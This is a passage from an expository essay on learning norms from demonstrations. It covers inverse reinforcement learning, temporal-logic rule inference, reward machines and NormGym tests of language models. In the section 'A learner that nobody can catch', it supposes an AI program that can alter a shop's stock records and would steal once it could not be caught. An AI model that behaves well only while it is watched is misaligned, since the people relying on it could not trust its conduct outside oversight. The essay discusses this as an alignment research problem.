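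Methods that infer prohibitions have the same problem. In Scobee and Sastry's method, one theft among the demonstrations eliminates the rule against theft. A soft constraint would allow for occasional thefts, but one learned from a shop full of thieves would permit as many thefts as they commit.

Allowing for mistakes in the demonstrations doesn't solve this either. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) treats imperfect demonstrations as scattered around the policy the teacher meant to show. It considers actions close to the recorded ones and looks for a simple policy that explains the overall trend. This suits a teacher who tries to hit a puck and often misses. But a shoplifter who walks out with the trinket every time has made no mistake, and the simplest policy that explains the behaviour is to steal.

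Kasenberg (2017) points out in *AI Ethics* that people don't always do what is right, so watching them can't be a robot's only way to learn moral norms. The learner also needs to know which demonstrators to trust, or someone has to tell it that theft is wrong. Arnold and colleagues add that an IRL learner is hard to correct through conversation, because it has no explicit rule that a person could find and change.

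### Honest or only afraid

A learner can also make the opposite mistake in the shop. If *p* is 0.5, stealing is worth only 10, so even a shopper with no scruples usually buys. A learner that sees repeated purchases may conclude that the customers respect a rule, when they are only afraid of the cameras.

The calculation from the two bridges shows how much a purchase reveals. Suppose that β is 0.1 per dollar, every shopper either buys or steals, and a shopper who respects the rule always buys.

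| Chance of being caught | Value of stealing | How often a shopper with no scruples steals | Factor by which one purchase multiplies the odds of a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 95% | 21 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 88% | 8.4 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 50% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 12% | 1.14 |
| 0.9 | −30 | 0.2% | 1.002 |

Three purchases at *p* = 0.5 raise the probability of a rule from a prior of 5% to only about 7%. A learner that didn't know about the cameras would estimate the value of stealing at 60, and the same three purchases would raise its probability of a rule to 99.8%.

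People are deterred by their perceived chance of being caught, so a dummy camera may work as well as a real one. If all the shoppers might believe there is a camera that the learner doesn't know about, this limits the evidence just as ignorance of the shorter bridge did.

The best evidence comes from places where nobody is watching, such as an unattended fruit stall with a cash box. Plato imagined a similar test for people, a ring that makes its wearer invisible, and asked whether the wearer would still act justly.

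### A learner that nobody can catch

A learner can predict purchases in the same shop, with the same cameras, without learning why people pay. The reason matters if the learner will act for itself and can't be caught, for example because it is a program that can alter the shop's stock records.

Suppose two learners have watched the shop at *p* = 0.5. The first adopts the reward of a frightened shopper, including the loss of 100 for being caught. When *p* falls to zero, it values stealing at 60 and buying at 30, so it steals. The second has inferred a prohibition on stealing, so it still buys. If the shoppers were only afraid of being caught, the second learner has misread them, but it behaves better than they would.

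For a learner like this, mistaking honest people for people afraid of being caught is more dangerous than the reverse. If cameras were running during every demonstration, the recordings contain little evidence that people were honest rather than afraid.

Mistaking fear for respect can also do harm. A shopkeeper who relied on the second learner's predictions might remove the cameras and lose the stock to theft. People also fear things that have nothing to do with rules. They keep out of a flooded street because they might drown, and an autonomous rescue boat that treated this as a prohibition would stay out too, leaving them stranded.

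It therefore helps to know where a penalty comes from. A flood harms anyone who enters it, but a shop owner punishes theft because they object to it. The punishment is evidence of a rule even if every customer obeys only out of fear. An MDP, however, may represent both the harm and the punishment as a reward of −100.

NormGym, the test of language models in simulated communities, defines a norm by what the community sanctions, not by what is physically possible. But the newcomer's reward is its task reward minus a penalty for each sanction. An agent that only maximized this total would have no reason to obey the norm where nobody could sanction a violation. The models also learned mainly from sanctions on their own actions, so a model that was never caught would lack its main source of evidence about the norms.

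Li and colleagues also checked whether a model would mistake a shared habit for a norm. They took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score and gave all the other agents an extra habit that carried no sanction. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, and its score stayed perfect on six of the eight norms.

### Care only with consent

Some rules forbid an action at one moment and require it at another, depending on what happened earlier. *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) gives the example of a robot that looks after a patient. The robot should provide care if the patient's last signal gave consent, and withhold care if that signal withdrew consent.

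At each step, the patient gives consent with probability 0.1, withdraws it with probability 0.1, and otherwise gives no signal. The state records the current signal, if any, and whether the robot provided care on the previous step, so there are six states.

In each of 500 trials, the learner saw 30 demonstrations that followed the rule, each 30 steps long. It then used a standard IRL program to infer a reward for each state. In every trial, the resulting policy chose the wrong action on 30% to 70% of the steps.

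A reward of this kind can't express the rule. The robot's actions don't affect the patient's signals, so an action changes only whether the next state records that the robot provided care. That record has the same value whatever the last signal was, so the best policy is to always provide care if the value is positive and never to provide it if the value is negative. Either policy is wrong about half the time.

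Kasenberg and colleagues' conclusion that standard IRL can't learn this rule at all is too strong for their example, because the state includes the robot's previous action, which can serve as a memory. The robot only has to obey a signal when there is one and otherwise repeat its last action. A reward for each combination of state and action could produce this behaviour, and a behaviour cloner could learn it by counting what the demonstrator did in each of the six states.

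The difficulty arises when the state contains no such memory. If the state recorded only the current signal, the demonstrator would both provide and withhold care in the same state, "no signal". A method that discards every prohibition that a demonstration violates would then always allow care without a signal.

Arnold and colleagues give an example of a rule that no reward based only on the current state and action can capture. In everyday terms, a robot moves between three rooms in a row and must leave the middle room by the door opposite the one it entered. The state shows only which room the robot is in. A robot that picks a door at random in the middle room is wrong half the time. One that always picks the same door goes back and forth between two rooms, breaking the rule on almost every pass.

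In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove more generally that some tasks can't be captured by any reward of this kind. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the robot's position. If always going left and always going up are both optimal, then both moves must be optimal in every cell the two routes share. A robot that switches between them can then earn as much reward while breaking the rule.

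Many ordinary rules depend on what has already happened. In Kasenberg's example, whether a tenant has to pay rent today depends on whether they have already paid this month.

### Searching for rules in temporal logic

Kasenberg and colleagues propose inferring an explicit rule instead of a reward. They write rules in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The consent rule has two parts, both of which must always hold. Once the patient gives consent, the robot provides care at every following step until the patient withdraws consent. Once the patient withdraws consent, the robot provides no care until the patient consents again.

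The search method comes from Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*. It gives each candidate rule a violation cost: the smallest number of steps one would have to delete from a record for the rest to obey the rule, with later steps counting for less. The score of a rule is

(violation cost of the demonstrations) − (violation cost of random behaviour)

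A good rule has a very negative score. Suppose the candidate rule is "the battery is never flat", and the battery is flat on 1 of 20 steps in the demonstration but on 9 of 20 under random behaviour. Ignoring the discount, the score is 1 − 9 = −8. A rule that nobody can break, such as "the battery is either flat or not flat", scores zero.

The search is also biased toward short rules. It starts with a population of formulas, then combines and alters the better ones over 50 generations. To score a formula, the program converts it into a small machine that stores only the part of the history the rule depends on, which for the consent rule is the last signal.

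Unlike most methods for inferring prohibitions, this one compares the demonstrator with random behaviour instead of with someone pursuing a reward, so it doesn't account for how tempting each untaken action was. In the shop, a random shopper sometimes puts the trinket back on the shelf, but people who came to buy it don't. The rule "never put the trinket back" could therefore score well, even though putting it back would have gained them nothing. The method also doesn't distinguish honest shoppers from frightened ones, because "never leave with an unpaid trinket" fits both equally well.

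Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the search in two small worlds. In the first, the demonstrator always tried to bring about a good state, but each attempt had only a 1% chance of working. When the score depended only on the states that occurred, 18 of 20 runs returned a rule that nothing can satisfy. When the score accounted for the demonstrator's actions, all 20 runs found the true rule, "the state is always good".

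In the second world, a robot had to keep vacuuming until the room was clean. The search never returned this rule but always found the simpler "the room is always clean", which leads to the same behaviour. One search took about nine hours, although the world had only 77 states. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that an ordinary reward would have worked in both worlds.

Kasenberg and colleagues argue that the search could in principle find the consent rule, but they expect it to take a long time and don't test this. They tested the search on demonstrators that followed no norm and only pursued random rewards on a 4-by-4 grid. In many of the 50 trials, a robot that obeyed the inferred rules earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator. They count this as an advantage, because describing an agent as following a rule can be useful even when the description isn't literally true. The result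 also means that a rule can reproduce someone's behaviour well without being the reason for it.

The more recent *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) combines a search over temporal-logic rules with the two-player game of Kim and colleagues, so a good rule has to separate the demonstrations from reward-seeking policies instead of from random behaviour. In one task, the true rule was to always avoid red areas and to avoid blue areas until reaching a green one. From 20 demonstrations, the method learned a formula with a slightly different structure that required nearly the same behaviour, with distances close to the true ones.

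Cho and colleagues then used the learned rules in new settings. With one exception, the earlier methods broke the true rule in more than 85.9% of episodes. The new method had the lowest violation rate on every task, but it still broke the rule in 63.3% of episodes when the task was fitting a peg into a tilted hole. Most of those violations were slight, and an episode counted as a violation if even one step broke the rule.

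Even an exact formula can miss the purpose of a rule. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, argue that a norm often has a spirit that a rigid reading doesn't capture, and that learning this spirit requires common-sense reasoning as well as data. For example, a patient may decline care, then fall and lose consciousness. A robot that rigidly followed the rule requiring consent would leave the patient on the floor.

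### Adding the history to the state

An ordinary reward would be enough if the state included the patient's last signal. Kasenberg and colleagues accept this, but point out that someone first has to know that the last signal matters. They consider three ways to arrange this.

The designers could choose in advance which facts about the past to include in the state, but knowing which ones matter to a norm is almost the same as knowing the norm. They could instead include the whole past. With three possibilities at each step (consent, withdrawal or no signal), there are about 206 trillion histories of 30 steps. The robot would never be in the same state twice, so it could not apply what it had learned in one state to another.

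The third way is for the learner to work out what to remember as it goes along. Kasenberg and colleagues say their search does this when it turns a formula into a machine, and they accept that other methods could do it while learning a reward.

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) have since developed such a method in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*. If the demonstrator behaves differently in the same state after two different histories, the learner infers that the demonstrator's memory must differ between them. It then searches for the smallest memory that explains all such differences. The learner doesn't need information about which events matter, but it needs an upper limit on the number of memory settings.

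Shehab and colleagues prove that histories longer than

(number of states) × (maximum number of memory settings)²

steps add nothing. In the consent example, with three possible signals as the states and two memory settings, that is 12 steps. The result assumes that the learner knows how the demonstrator would act after every history up to this length. There are more than half a million 12-step histories, so Shehab and colleagues also developed a version that asks for the most useful ones. They tested the approach only on small grids.

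This weakens the claim that nobody can know what to add to the state, but it doesn't show why the demonstrator acts differently after different histories. A robot might stop providing care because consent is required, or because patients who have withdrawn consent tend to hit it.

Language models also do worse on norms that can depend on history. In NormGym, some norms depend only on where an agent goes. Others concern how or when it acts, such as having to visit a certain area before sitting down. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 69.4% of the first kind and 48.5% of the second, while Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 36.1% and 0%. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, it succeeded on 100% of the first kind but only 84.8% of the second, so part of the difficulty is following such norms even when the model knows them.

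### Misreading people

A learner can also go wrong by misunderstanding how people choose. In an essay on using IRL to learn human values, Steinhardt and Evans describe several ways this happens. In the simplest, the learner wrongly believes that someone could have taken an action, so it may infer that the person strongly prefers not to take it.

False beliefs are another source of error. In one of their examples, a person walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew it was closed would infer that they like walking, not that they wanted a drink. If the person had passed an open café on the way, a learner looking for prohibitions might conclude that going into the open one was forbidden.

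People also put things off. Steinhardt and Evans imagine that Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last possible day. A perfectly rational person would do it on the first day or not at all, since waiting only makes the reward slightly smaller. They ran IRL with a model that allowed for random mistakes but not for procrastination. After six days of waiting, the inferred probability that Alice didn't care about the task was very high. Even when she finished it, the estimate of how much she cared rose to only a little above its starting point. With a second model, which allowed for Alice giving too much weight to the present, the probability that she didn't care never became high.

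A learner that already knew how much the paper mattered to Alice would instead mistake each day she waited for evidence that something prohibited her from working on it.

Long-term plans cause similar problems. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A learner that infers the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A learner that models the plan but gets a few details wrong may predict less accurately, so accurate predictions don't show that a learner has found the right motive. The first learner's mistake appears later, when a shortcut to the goal opens up and the person stops doing the boring work. Similarly, a student who turns down every party before an exam may seem to be forbidden from attending them. Much of the available data is short records of many different people, which may include the refusals but not the exam.

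Theoretical results differ on how much such errors matter. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that a small bias in behaviour can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. But they identify reasonable assumptions under which the reward error grows only in proportion to the error in the model of the person. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, work out exactly how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the reward error exceeds a given limit.

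The inference is weak for actions that people almost never take. Under the exp(βR) model with β = 1, someone who chooses an action once in 1,000 opportunities must value it about 7 units less than the alternative, and someone who chooses it once in a million must value it about 14 units less. The inferred dislike doubles, though most records would not show the difference in behaviour.

More varied observations would correct many of these mistakes. Switching off the cameras separates honest shoppers from frightened ones, and opening a shortcut shows whether someone enjoys boring work. But Steinhardt and Evans describe a smoker, Bob, for whom this doesn't work. Bob would go on smoking even if an effective treatment were available, perhaps because he denies the risks or expects to relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his choices in many situations, but it may still be false.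 Similarly, an observer could watch someone stay silent in any number of meetings without learning whether the silence came from a rule or from a fear that the person would rather not have.
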